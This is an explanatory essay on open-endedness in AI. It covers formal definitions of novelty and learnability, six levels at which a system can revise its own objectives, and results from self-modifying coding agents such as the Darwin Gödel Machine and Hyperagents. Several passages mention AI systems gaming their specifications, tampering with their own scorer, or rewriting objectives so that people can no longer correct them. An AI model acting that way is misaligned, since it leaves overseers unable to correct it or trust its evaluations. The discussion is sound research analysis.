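# Open-endedness in what a system produces and in what it aims at

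## Artifacts, goals and objectives: the background

Open-endedness is the capacity of a system to produce new things indefinitely. Biological evolution is the standard example, and human technology is another. Researchers in artificial life, robotics and machine learning have tried for decades to build software with this capacity. Some of their systems produce new things under a fixed aim, while others also generate or rewrite their aims.

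Two hypothetical machines write melodies day and night. Both start with the same scoring rule from their makers, which rewards melodies that differ from everything the machine has written before and that a listener can hum after three hearings. Each machine writes a batch, scores it, keeps the best few melodies and varies them to make the next batch. The first machine's rule never changes. After some years, the second machine replaces its rule with one it made itself, which rewards melodies that are awkward to play on a piano, and some years later it replaces that rule too. Both machines would keep surprising a listener, who might never work out from the sound alone which one was playing, but only the second has changed its goal.

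Perhaps any fixed rule eventually runs out of melodies worth hearing, and a fixed-rule machine has to start changing its rule to keep surprising people. We need to define a few terms before we can discuss whether this is true.

### Terms

An *artifact* is anything a system produces that someone can judge to be new or not, such as a melody. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) treat the Go-playing program AlphaGo as a producer of artifacts. Its artifacts are the series of policies that came out of its training, where a policy is a complete recipe for choosing moves. In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) point out that one *observer* may consider an output new while another considers it a repetition. They add that the observer can be a person or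 a program with a built-in measure of novelty.

An *objective* is the criterion that scores and selects a system's outputs. AlphaGo's objective is winning at Go, which stayed the same while its policies changed. A *goal* is a particular outcome that a system is trying to bring about at a given time. If the fixed-rule machine plans to compose a slow waltz in a minor key this afternoon and a fugue tomorrow, its goal changes but its objective stays the same. The set of possible goals a system can represent is its *goal space*, and a standing criterion for choosing among them is a *meta-objective*. One example is "Choose the kind of piece at which you are improving fastest." Another is the requirement that each melody differ from all earlier ones, which steers the search without naming a particular melody. *Goal revision* is a change in what a system ultimately selects for. Deleting the scoring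 rule is goal revision, but moving from the waltz to the fugue is not, and several kinds of change fall in between.

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent acts, receives observations and a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy so as to collect more reward. Sigaud and colleagues write such a problem as ⟨O, A, T, R⟩: the observations, the actions, a transition function T that gives the probabilities of the next observation from the history so far, and a reward function R that assigns a number to that history. The goal-conditioned version adds a goal space G, and the reward function becomes

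R : Hₜ × G → ℝ,

where Hₜ is the set of possible histories up to time t. The same behaviour can now earn a high reward under one goal and none under another. R may remain a single fixed function for the agent's whole life while the goal that goes into it changes every minute. Nothing in the definition settles whether the environment, another agent or the agent itself supplies that goal.

In *evolutionary search*, a program alters copies of artifacts in a population or recombines their parts, and some of the results are selected to reproduce. Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music* describes an experiment in which listeners chose which tunes would reproduce. "We just let public taste decide," said Armand Leroi, a biologist at Imperial College London who took part in the work. The objective in such an experiment could drift even if the software stayed the same, because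 the objective depends on the listeners' taste.

Many of these systems keep an *archive*, a store of past artifacts that the search builds on and compares new artifacts with. Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures, built up an archive as visitors branched off from pictures that others had left. Each visitor followed their own taste, and the collection spread in many directions instead of converging on a best picture. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) attempts to rebuild Picbreeder, replacing the visitors with vision-language models, which are programs that handle images and text together. One of its research questions is whether a crowd of simulated personalities produces open-ended dynamics or merely pulls the search toward a fixed set of endpoints.

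A vision-language model is one kind of *foundation model*, a large model that developers train on very broad data, much of it from the internet, and then put to many uses. Hughes and colleagues suggest using foundation models both to produce sensible variations on existing artifacts and to judge which variations people would find interesting, since the training data contain evidence of what interests people. A model that judges interest this way serves as a scoring rule, though nobody wrote the rule down. *Alignment* is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what the people responsible for it intend, and to keep doing so as the system changes.

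### Two lines of descent

Sigaud and colleagues found no use of "open-ended" for intelligent machines earlier than 1969, when A. V. Reader argued that humans can master an unlimited range of tasks, so no finite series of tests could prove a machine their equal. Reader also argued that a machine could keep up with humans only by learning. Later researchers have applied the term either to what a system or its surroundings produce or to the learner.

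Artificial life, the field that studies life-like processes by building them in software, hardware or chemistry, looked for open-endedness in what a system produces. Its evolutionary programs tended to settle on a fixed point or go round in cycles, and in 2003 Russell Standish asked under what conditions "an evolutionary system [will] continue to produce novel forms". *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, which is to build a virtual world with the features of nature that seem to matter, let it run, and find out how long the novelty lasts and why it fails. Tierra, Avida and PolyWorld are well-known examples. The field's definitions fit this procedure. Tim Taylor's, from 1999, requires components that keep evolving new forms and do not halt at an optimum, while Mark Bedau's, from 1998, requires significantly new kinds of adaptive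 response to significantly new kinds of challenge. Neither requires the creatures to set or change their own aims.

Machine learning researchers applied this outlook to training environments. Jürgen Schmidhuber's PowerPlay (2013) invents new problems to keep challenging a learner. POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (2019), pairs each simulated agent with a terrain, mutates the terrains, trains the agents on them and occasionally moves an agent from one terrain to another. Hughes and colleagues report that agents trained this way solved terrains they could not have learned to solve through direct training. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis in the same tradition, defines an open-ended system as one that continuously generates novel and learnable challenges. None of this requires a change in what counts as success. Like the fixed-rule machine that produces melodies,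 POET produces new terrains, but as *TerraLingua* (2026) puts it, POET "still optimizes a pre-specified objective", namely completing the task.

Developmental robotics began from the way children learn. Juyang Weng and colleagues proposed in 2000 and 2001 that a machine should develop its abilities by interacting with the world, under a built-in developmental program whose programmer does not know what tasks the machine will meet. Around 2004 Andrew Barto, Satinder Singh and others provided a mechanism to drive such development. They based learning algorithms on the psychological concept of intrinsic motivation, which means doing something because it is enjoyable in itself. In 2011 Gianluca Baldassarre argued from biology that drives such as hunger monitor the state of the body and help an animal acquire material resources, while intrinsic motivations monitor how much the brain is learning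 and lead the animal to acquire skills that become useful only later. He concluded that only intrinsic motivations had the potential to yield open-ended learning machines.

Researchers introduced goals as the means by which a drive of this kind organises learning. A robot that sets itself the goal of opening a drawer has something definite to practise and a way to tell whether it has succeeded. An *autotelic agent* generates its own goals and its own signals of success. Sigaud and colleagues distinguish it from an extrinsic agent, which gets its goals from outside, and call an agent teachable if other agents can influence how it generates goals. They also caution that an agent may set its own goals all its life and still not be open-ended, because it may keep drawing on the same limited set. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) keeps the old division, treating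 open-ended environments and open-ended learning agents as separate objects of study.

An autotelic agent changes its goals all the time, but the drive that selects them can be one its designers wrote and never altered. It would therefore be a mistake to match these lineages to the melody machines by pairing artificial life with the fixed rule and developmental robotics with the changing one.

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters, tools to list, read and write files. The system prompt, a standing instruction, encouraged the agent to be curious, and the agent had to propose its own task whenever the user gave none. After each run it could leave notes in a file for later runs. When choosing its own tasks, it set out to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number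 checker, a palindrome checker and several checkers for perfect and square numbers. It repeated a task when its notes failed to record the earlier attempt, and it explored its files only if the system prompt had encouraged it to. Its goals changed from run to run under the same standing instruction. Nachkov and colleagues hold that "there is no absolute open-endedness", since every system works within its architecture, objectives and environment. Their observations are qualitative and the model was small even for 2025, so the dull list of tasks is weak evidence about what a stronger model would choose. They suspect that the model was never trained to generate tasks.

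A system can also change the space it searches without changing its objective. Soros and colleagues draw on the philosopher Margaret Boden, who distinguished exploratory creativity, which finds new items in a given conceptual space, from transformational creativity, which changes the rules of the space so that previously unthinkable items become possible. If the fixed-rule machine switched from the twelve-note scale to quarter-tones, its music might change beyond recognition, and the switch would arguably be transformational, but the machine would still use the scoring rule its makers wrote.

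### The question and its stakes

Can a fixed meta-objective set by people produce novelty indefinitely, or must the system eventually revise its goals? *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026), a speculative theoretical paper, argues that fixed values cannot sustain open-endedness, even in a system whose way of thinking keeps adapting, and that the system must be able to evaluate and transform its own goals. Soros and colleagues leave a related question open: whether creative autonomy, which involves independence from a programmer's instructions, is necessary to bring open-endedness and creativity closer together.

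The melody machines show a difficulty for anyone who thinks that goals must change. Some procedure led the rule-changing machine to its piano rule rather than to another. If that procedure applies a fixed criterion, the machine has a fixed meta-objective one level up, which its makers may have written. So anyone who holds this view needs to specify which goals must change, and up to what level.

Whether a fixed, human-set meta-objective can sustain novelty matters much more if Hughes and colleagues are right that open-endedness is essential to artificial superhuman intelligence, meaning AI that performs a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. They argue that people and societies accumulate knowledge by open-ended invention, that a system meant to surpass them needs the same ability, and that training on ever larger fixed datasets is unlikely to produce it. The system would have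 to create its own explanations and refine or discard them against some source of evidence. If a fixed meta-objective can sustain novelty, such a system need not choose its own ends, and developers could in principle have both continued discovery and a stable aim. If it cannot, developers who want discovery to continue would have to let the system rewrite the objective they had aligned, so innovation and stable alignment may conflict.

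Warnings about open-ended systems often treat what a system produces and what it aims at together. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) lists loss of predictability, emergent misalignment and the difficulty of keeping control once a system has evolved beyond its initial design assumptions. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) presents a coding agent that modifies its own code. In the paper's safety discussion, the developers say they are confident that their experiments were never unsafe, but concede that scaled-up versions could be.

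Loss of predictability affects both melody machines. If they produced molecules instead of melodies, even the machine with the fixed rule could produce a poison that its makers never foresaw. Hughes and colleagues name other failures that can occur without any change of goal, including specification gaming, where a system satisfies the letter of its objective but defeats its purpose, and goal misgeneralisation, where a system pursues a goal it learned in training in situations where that goal is wrong. A fixed objective therefore does not guarantee good behaviour, but it does give people something they can modify. Hughes and colleagues observe that open-ended systems often lack a well-defined objective that a designer could modify, and they consider directing such a system toward any objective without ending its open-endedness an open problem. The makers of the fixed-rule machine can read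 its rule and correct it if it is bad, but the same correction to the rule-changing machine might last only until the machine next rewrites its rule.

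## What makes a stream of artifacts open-ended

Researchers have not agreed on what a system's output must be like for the system to be open-ended, so whether either melody machine qualifies depends on the definition. Besides Taylor's and Bedau's definitions, Soros and colleagues quote one from 2008 that requires that complexity be able to increase indefinitely, and one by John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry that requires only that the possible types far outnumber the individuals. Artificial life also has no standard measure of open-endedness.

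Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness for any system, evolutionary or not, in a way that an experimenter could test after choosing an observer. Their definition formalises the artificial-life researcher Lisa Soros's aphorism that, in watching an open-ended system, "we'll be surprised in a way that makes sense in retrospect".

### Novelty and learnability

A system S produces artifacts X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on. An observer O who has seen the first t of them has a statistical model X̂ₜ, which predicts any later artifact. The loss ℓ(t, T) is the size of the observer's error on artifact T after seeing only the first t. From the perspective of O, the system is open-ended if and only if its artifacts are both novel and learnable. Novelty requires that

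for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)],

where E averages over any randomness in the system. In words, freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment and pick any later artifact, and some artifact further on will be harder still to predict. Learnability requires that

for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

The more of the past the observer has seen, the better they must predict any given future artifact. This condition is strict, because a single confusing artifact that makes later ones harder to predict would violate it. Hughes and colleagues suggest a looser variant in which the observer's loss only has to be unlikely to rise.

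The numerical examples below are not from the paper, but they follow directly from the two inequalities. Suppose a machine prints 1, 2, 3 and so on, and an observer guesses that every future number will equal the last one seen. If the loss is the distance between the guess and the number, then ℓ(t, T) = T − t. After 10 numbers the loss on the 20th is 10, and after 15 it is 5, so the sequence is learnable. It is also novel, because an observer who stopped watching after 10 numbers would be wrong by 10 on the 20th, by 11 on the 21st, and so on without limit.

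Suppose the loss is ℓ(t, T) = 1 − 2^−(T−t). After 10 artifacts, the loss is 1/2 on the 11th, 3/4 on the 12th and 7/8 on the 13th. It always rises, so novelty holds, but each rise is half the one before. The loss on the 20th artifact falls from about 0.999 after 10 artifacts to about 0.969 after 15, so learnability holds too. The novelty condition requires unpredictability to keep growing but sets no minimum for the growth. If a loss has a ceiling, its rises must shrink towards zero.

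In that example, an observer who keeps watching still has a loss of 1/2 on every next artifact, but even this loss can shrink towards zero. Suppose the machine instead prints 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on for the same naive observer. The loss is then 2^−t − 2^−T, which rises with T and falls with t, so both conditions hold. Yet after ten numbers, the observer's loss on any later number is less than a thousandth. The definition therefore counts a system as open-ended even if its novelty shrinks towards zero.

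*An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* closes this gap for *bandits*, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a noisy reward. It argues that an agent could meet the older definition by producing novel and learnable policies forever without learning anything that improves its performance. It defines the *bit-equivalent* of a reward level as the least information about the environment that an agent needs to earn that reward on average. An environment is open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose average bit-equivalent grows in proportion to time, so the growth cannot slow. A bandit with k possible actions is not open-ended, because identifying any action takes at most log k units of information. Even a bandit with infinitely many actions is not open-ended if their average rewards are independent draws from one distribution, because the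 average bit-equivalent then grows no faster than the logarithm of time.

One environment that passes is an endless row of switches, each of which adds a fixed but unknown amount to the reward. The amounts come from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, so most switches lower the reward and the agent has to find out which ones raise it. An agent that studies the first few switches and gradually widens its attention achieves the required growth. This proves that an agent can keep acquiring useful information indefinitely under a reward function that never changes. However, the result covers only bandits, the designer has to set how fast the agent's attention widens, and the supply of switches is endless by construction.

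### Televisions, readers and Go players

The *noisy television* is the standard test case for definitions of this kind. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) describes it as a thought experiment in which an agent rewarded for its prediction errors stays in front of a screen of white noise, because the noise never becomes predictable. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), researchers put a television in a simulated maze, gave the agent an action that changed the channel, and found that such randomness can be a problem.

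Researchers still use the test. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) turns it into a grid of 900 cells, each showing a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In half the cells the pattern never changes, and in the other half every visit brings a random one. A model that guessed 0.5 for every pixel would have an error of about 7.07. One of Jürgen Schmidhuber's curiosity rules from 1991 rewards prediction error. After 35,000 steps under that rule, the agent's average error on the unchanging cells was 7.11, no better than guessing. Another of his 1991 rules, which rewards improvement in prediction, brought the error down to 2.94.

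Hughes and colleagues treat the television as the system being judged. If it shows uniform noise, an observer gradually learns the distribution of the pixels, after which only chance variation remains, so the television is learnable but stops being novel. Their inequality is stricter than this account. Under it, the television is never novel, because every frame comes from the same distribution and an observer who stops learning at any moment would find all future frames equally hard to predict on average. In a second version, someone periodically switches the television to an arbitrary new distribution. Each switch may bring something novel, but the television is not learnable because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

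The argument about uniform noise also applies to a foundation model trained on a fixed dataset. An observer who can model that dataset will eventually find nothing novel in the output, so Hughes and colleagues do not count current foundation models as open-ended. They allow that regular retraining or new material in a model's context could change this.

Novelty without learnability is also a problem in practice. *TerraLingua* describes a simulated world in which language-model agents make artifacts and build on each other's. In the Abundance and Artifact Cost conditions, agents produced novel artifacts at a higher rate than in the core version, but average complexity was lower (0.63 and 0.60, compared with 0.68). The extra novelty came from noisier generation, and the agents did less to extend existing artifacts.

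A stream of artifacts can stop being open-ended because of the observer's limits. Suppose someone reads ever more complex articles from a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Now and then an article is more surprising than any before it, and earlier articles help with later ones, so the series is open-ended to this reader until their memory is full. Learnability fails once they begin to forget earlier material, since a reader who no longer knows what a derivative is will struggle with the chain rule. Hughes and colleagues conclude that human technology stays open-ended to humans only because we compress what we know into a form that our collective memory can hold. The output of an artificial system with a larger memory might remain open-ended to that system long after people could no longer follow it.

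To handle such limits, they introduce a time horizon τ. A system is *finitely* open-ended if the conditions hold for t and T below τ, and *infinitely* open-ended if they hold on every timescale. AdA, an agent trained on a vast range of simulated tasks, produced novelty that began to level off after about a month of training, so its horizon is about a month. Read literally, the finite version can never hold, because after the last artifact before the horizon, no later artifact within it could be less predictable, so the definition needs some allowance at the end. No experiment of finite length can confirm the infinite version.

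AlphaGo is the most relevant example for the question of goals because its policies change while its objective stays fixed. The observer is a human expert. The policies win with moves that professionals would rarely choose. According to Hughes and colleagues, people who study AlphaGo's play improve their win rate against it, but its later policies still beat them. Its output is therefore both novel to human players and learnable by them.

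They support the claim that people learn from AlphaGo by citing *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023). The study analysed more than 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021, using KataGo, another superhuman program, to compare each move with the best alternative. Move quality changed little until 2016, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat a world champion that year and other superhuman programs followed. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game. The gap in quality between novel and familiar moves narrowed from about 0.61 points on the study's index to about 0.09. Quality also rose among the roughly 60 per cent of moves that differed from the program's choice, so memorisation cannot fully explain the improvement.

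This is good evidence that professionals learned from superhuman programs, but Shin and colleagues did not measure anyone's win rate against AlphaGo. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) reports that players' decisions changed little after AlphaGo's debut and improved once open-source programs and analysis tools became available. AlphaGo's policies may therefore be much less learnable to someone who sees only finished games than to someone who can use a program to analyze any position.

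Whether a program is open-ended also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine an oracle that knows the perfect strategy for Go and predicts only how each policy will fare against that strategy. The oracle would find nothing novel in AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor. An average player would find AlphaZero's policies novel earlier in training than an expert would, and would at some point stop being able to learn from them. A system can also be open-ended without having explored everything. Other researchers found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero and are simple enough for amateurs to learn.

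If the loss is a win rate, it cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the growth in unpredictability must eventually fade, as in the 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 case. AlphaGo is therefore a clear example of a system with a fixed objective and open-ended output over a finite horizon, but it is much weaker evidence about an infinite horizon.

### A weaker definition

Sigaud and colleagues require less. In their definition, an observer considers a process open-ended if, after any time t, it eventually generates a token (their word for an artifact) that is new from that observer's perspective. The new token may come after a long wait, and earlier tokens need not help anyone predict it.

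They prove that even this requires the process to generate unboundedly many distinct tokens. Let |Tokₜ| be the number of distinct tokens up to time t. By the definition, there is a later time t′ at which |Tokₜ′| ≥ |Tokₜ| + 1. Repeating this step N times gives a time at which the number has grown by at least N, for any N. A process that cycles through a finite set of tokens, however large, is therefore not open-ended.

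They acknowledge that trivial processes count as open-ended. An agent might aim to count to ever larger numbers, or to travel at ever higher speeds that approach its top speed without reaching it. They mainly address this by requiring a more demanding observer, who accepts only tokens that are substantially or interestingly new. The two conditions of Hughes and colleagues do not exclude such cases by themselves. The counting machine and the machine that prints 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 have the same form as these two goals, and both satisfied the conditions for the naive observer. An observer who worked out the rule would predict every number exactly and find no novelty.

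The definitions disagree about novelty that nobody can learn from. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes a television that shows an infinite series of new images and could keep an exploring agent watching forever. Under Sigaud and colleagues' definition, the television would be open-ended for any observer who found each image new, whereas Hughes and colleagues' definition requires that the earlier images help the observer predict the later ones.

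### What the definition leaves out

Neither definition mentions the system's objective. A system could satisfy the conditions of Hughes and colleagues with one fixed objective, a new one every day, or none. *ROTATE* (2025) presents a method for training agents to cooperate with unfamiliar teammates. Regret, roughly the shortfall from the best achievable result, drives the training. The paper argues that the method meets Hughes and colleagues' definition, and it bases this argument only on how predictable the method's artifacts are.

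Sheth and colleagues adopt the definition with almost the same inequalities, then describe open-ended AI as having no fixed, explicitly specified objective. The inequalities do not imply this, and AlphaGo is a counterexample. Their discussion of systems that drift away from human values is sounder. They say that such drift cannot be derived from novelty and learnability alone, and they add a separate loss for alignment.

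Other writers define open-endedness to include revision. In *A Matter of Time* (2026), an open-ended agent must be able to change the rules and distinctions by which it constructs its own future, and an agent that only adjusts parameters within an established repertoire is merely adaptive. Under this definition, a machine that could never revise its rules would not be open-ended, whatever it played. The definition alone would settle whether endless novelty requires such revision.

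*Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) uses a scheme by Wolfgang Banzhaf and colleagues that defines novelty relative to a model of the system. A change the model already covers is *variation*. A change that alters the model is *innovation*, and one that alters the metamodel, the concepts used to write the model, is *transformation*. An open-ended system continually produces innovation and transformation. This scheme does not require goals to change either, because although a new scoring rule would count as innovation if the model included the old one, a new kind of instrument might also count.

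### The observer's loss and the system that observes itself

Goals can re-enter Hughes and colleagues' definition through the loss. The definition has no separate term for interestingness, because the observer expresses it by choosing which features of an artifact to predict. For example, a research student who follows another laboratory's papers will ignore the font and try to predict the methods. Similarly, if the fixed-rule melody machine ran out of new rhythms but kept producing new harmonies, it would stop being open-ended for a listener who attended only to rhythm but remain open-ended for one who attended to harmony.

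The definition allows any change in the system's goals, but the observer must fix the loss in advance, without any knowledge of the system. Otherwise an observer could ignore the system's artifacts, make up others that were novel and learnable, and declare the system open-ended. But people's interests change, often because of what they have seen. If a listener cares about rhythm after 10 melodies and harmony after 15, ℓ(10, 20) and ℓ(15, 20) measure different things, and comparing them doesn't show whether the listener has learned.

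A search can also use an observer's standard as its objective. In *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024), a program looks for simulations whose images keep differing from their earlier ones in a vision-language model's representation. According to the paper, this representation "embodies the observer". The search has a fixed goal, even though the simulated creatures need no goals of their own.

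Hughes and colleagues leave open whether all reasonable observers would eventually agree. One possible standard of reasonable prediction is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that weighs every program that could have produced the data and favours shorter ones. They do not mention that the errors of such an observer shrink towards zero on the output of any deterministic program. If the melody machines run without randomness or outside input, both will eventually stop surprising the observer, because the rule-changing machine is also a program and the observer learns to predict its changes of rule. Goal revision would therefore bring no lasting novelty for an ideal observer, though it might for a listener with limited memory and time.

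Goals can also return because the definition allows a system to be its own observer. AlphaGo comes close to this in self-play, since it plays against its own policy and learns from what its search discovers. When a system uses its observations of itself to improve, Hughes and colleagues call the observer a *proxy observer*, because it is no longer outside the system. The proxy observer's loss then helps determine what the system does next, as a meta-objective would.

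Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, considers a closed system whose true purpose lies with an observer outside it, so the agent inside can learn only from stand-ins such as a reward function. In his example, the observer cares only about whether the agent has proved the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, but the agent earns one point for each new verified proof of a statement in a collection. That reward may lead the agent towards the hypothesis, or the agent may keep proving easier theorems. Schaul points out that reinforcement learning can use feedback to correct behaviour but cannot correct the feedback itself, which has to stay aligned with the observer throughout.

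A self-observing system that could rewrite its loss would break the rule that the loss be fixed in advance. It could keep rating its output as novel and learnable by changing what it counted as an error, even while an outside observer saw the same few artifacts repeated. Testing whether such a system was still open-ended would require a loss that it could not edit.

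## Levels at which a system can change its own objectives

A melody machine can change its goals in several ways that fall between switching from a waltz to a fugue and deleting its scoring rule. Researchers in reinforcement learning, computational creativity and self-improving software have each distinguished some of these changes, but no single field has distinguished them all. Combining their distinctions gives six ordered levels. The top two depend on the idea of an *outer test*, an evaluation that decides which versions of a system survive and that the system cannot edit.

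| Level | What the system can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Its outputs | The objective |
| 1 | Subgoals that serve the objective | The objective |
| 2 | Goals from a given goal space | The goal space and the drive that picks goals |
| 3 | The goal space | The drive that picks goal spaces and goals |
| 4 | Its measure of what is worth pursuing | The outer test |
| 5 | What used to be the outer test | At most some rule further up |

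AlphaGo's training is an example of level 0, since its objective was winning at Go throughout. This is observable because, even late in training, the criterion its makers wrote beforehand still predicts which policies the training favours.

A chess program that tries to capture a rook is at level 1. It pursues the rook only because capturing it helps win the game, and it will ignore the rook if it finds a checkmate. A goal is a subgoal if the system drops it once it stops serving the objective.

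EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s, is a plausible example of level 4. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, explain that Lenat's earlier program, the Automated Mathematician, used rules of thumb to propose, extend and evaluate mathematical concepts. EURISKO stored such rules as pieces of code that it could generate, modify and test, so it could, at least in principle, rewrite the rules it used to judge whether a concept was promising. Its user served as the outer test, interpreting the results and removing rules that had drifted in useless directions. Schmidhuber argued in 1987 that the program's success depended heavily on this help. The sign of level 4 is that, after a change, the system ranks the same candidates differently while the outer test scores them as before.

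The rule-changing melody machine is at level 5 if its scoring rule alone decides which melodies survive. At that level, it keeps melodies that the original rule would have rejected, which its makers could confirm by running the old rule on them. This doesn't prove that the machine is at level 5, because a program that tampered with its scorer just to get a higher score would also keep such melodies.

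Goal revision clearly occurs at level 5. Whether it occurs at level 4 depends on how much the outer test restricts the system. If EURISKO's user had accepted everything the program produced, the program's own rules of thumb would have determined what it pursued.

### Endless goals without a change of aim

Levels 2 and 3 correspond to two kinds of problem that Sigaud and colleagues define. In a *first-order* open-ended problem, an endless process supplies new goals, but every goal comes from the same goal space G. Their example is an agent whose goal is to count from 1 to N, with N growing forever. Here G is the set of whole numbers, and the reward function could be

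R(h, N) = 1 if the history h contains a count from 1 to N, and 0 otherwise.

The agent never runs out of goals, but R stays the same, and so does the rule for picking a larger N next time. The sign of level 2 is that every new goal is another value in the same format, which an observer could write down before the agent started.

In a *second-order* problem, one open-ended process generates a sequence of goal spaces and another generates goals within each space. The counting agent might start setting itself rhythms to tap, and later arrangements of blocks to build. The sign of level 3 is a goal that can't be expressed in the agent's original representation, such as a tower of blocks, which no value of N describes.

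Sigaud and colleagues admit that a second-order problem can be as trivial as a first-order one. An agent that counts sheep, then spoons, then clouds might technically keep acquiring new goal spaces. They say further conditions are needed to make the goals and goal spaces interesting. Their definition also doesn't specify what selects the spaces. A single *intrinsic drive*, a meta-objective built into the agent and computed from its own learning, could select all of them, for instance by favouring whatever the agent is learning fastest. The agent would then keep acquiring new kinds of goals while the drive that selects them stayed the same.

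Their broadest definition covers any endless sequence of reinforcement learning problems in which an open-ended process generates some defining element, such as the actions, the observations or the reward function. New reward functions do not necessarily place a system high on the ladder, because the process that generates them may lie outside the agent. When a teacher sets a different exam every week, for example, the pupil plays no part in changing what earns marks. A system's place on the ladder depends on what produces the change and by what criterion.

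### What the Darwin Gödel Machine can edit

In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), coding agents rewrite their own code but not the procedure that selects and tests them. The system starts with one agent, which has tools for running commands and editing files and is built on a foundation model that stays unchanged throughout. In each round, a fixed procedure picks a parent from an archive of agents. The parent examines the logs of its own attempts at a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The researchers' program then tests the resulting child agent on the benchmark. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

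After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench, where agents make changes to existing software projects. On the full version of Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves finer tools for viewing and editing files, and had learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best. These features also helped with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model not used in the run. On a sample of SWE-bench tasks, the original agent solved 19.0 per cent with this model and the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent.

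Keeping lower-scoring agents helped the system find better ones. In the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent, at rounds 4 and 56, a child scored below its parent but led to an agent that beat all its predecessors. Such a child is a *stepping stone*, an intermediate artifact that makes a later one reachable. When the researchers removed the archive and always modified the latest working agent, one bad change made later improvements harder. Progress soon tapered off when they kept the archive but had the original agent make all the modifications.

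The objective was fixed throughout. The agents could edit their own prompts, tools and workflow, but not the benchmark, the foundation model, the upkeep of the archive or the choice of parents. The step that proposed improvements was also partly fixed, because it used a prompt in which the researchers asked for a plan that would "improve the agent's coding ability". The agents chose which features to build, so the system reached level 1.

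### Hyperagents

The fixed prompt suited coding because an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at rewriting its own code, which isn't true of an agent that gets better at writing poetry. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore made the improvement step editable as well. A *hyperagent* is a single program that contains a task agent, which solves the tasks, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. The first meta agent's instruction is to modify any part of the code at a given location, with no stated aim. The direction comes from the evaluation results it can read and from a selection procedure that favours high scorers.

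| Component | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents, main runs | Hyperagents, preliminary runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-solving prompts, tools and workflow | Editable | Editable | Editable |
| Procedure that proposes improvements | Partly fixed | Editable | Editable |
| Choice of parents | Fixed | Fixed | Editable |
| Task set and evaluation | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Foundation model | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |

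The main experiments trained hyperagents on two kinds of task at once. In paper review, the agent reads a machine learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robotics, the agent writes a reward function, and a simulated four-legged robot learns to maximise it. The agents practised on making the robot walk forward, and in the final test they had to write a reward function that would make it raise its torso as high as possible.

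In the robotics task, the agent repeatedly invents objectives for the robot. These objectives are artifacts the agent produces, so inventing them does not revise the agent's own goal. A fixed measurement of how the robot walks, or of how high its torso rises, determines how well the agent has done.

The researchers ran each method five times for 100 rounds and reported the median score of the best agents on unseen test tasks. The original Darwin Gödel Machine scored 0.0 on both. The other results were as follows.

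| Method | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with the meta agent frozen | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without the archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The agent's reviewing improved less than the rise in its paper-review score from 0.0 to 0.710 suggests. The initial agent scored 0.0 because it did not use the required answer format, and the researchers acknowledge that part of the early gain came from learning that format. During one run, an agent that accepted 99 per cent of papers was right about 49 per cent of the time, so using the correct format and accepting nearly every paper would have produced more than half of the rise. An existing reviewing agent scored 0.630.

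The comparisons with the versions lacking self-modification or the archive also require caution. Both versions had a median score of 0.0 in paper review, which could mean that most of their runs never got past the formatting problem, or that they failed a preliminary check and received zeros on the remaining tasks. The 95 per cent interval for the version without the archive runs from 0.0 to 0.560, so at least one run probably did much better. Still, the full system significantly outperformed both reduced versions on both tasks, which is fair evidence that the archive and the editable meta agent each helped. Its lead over the hand-customised Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant.

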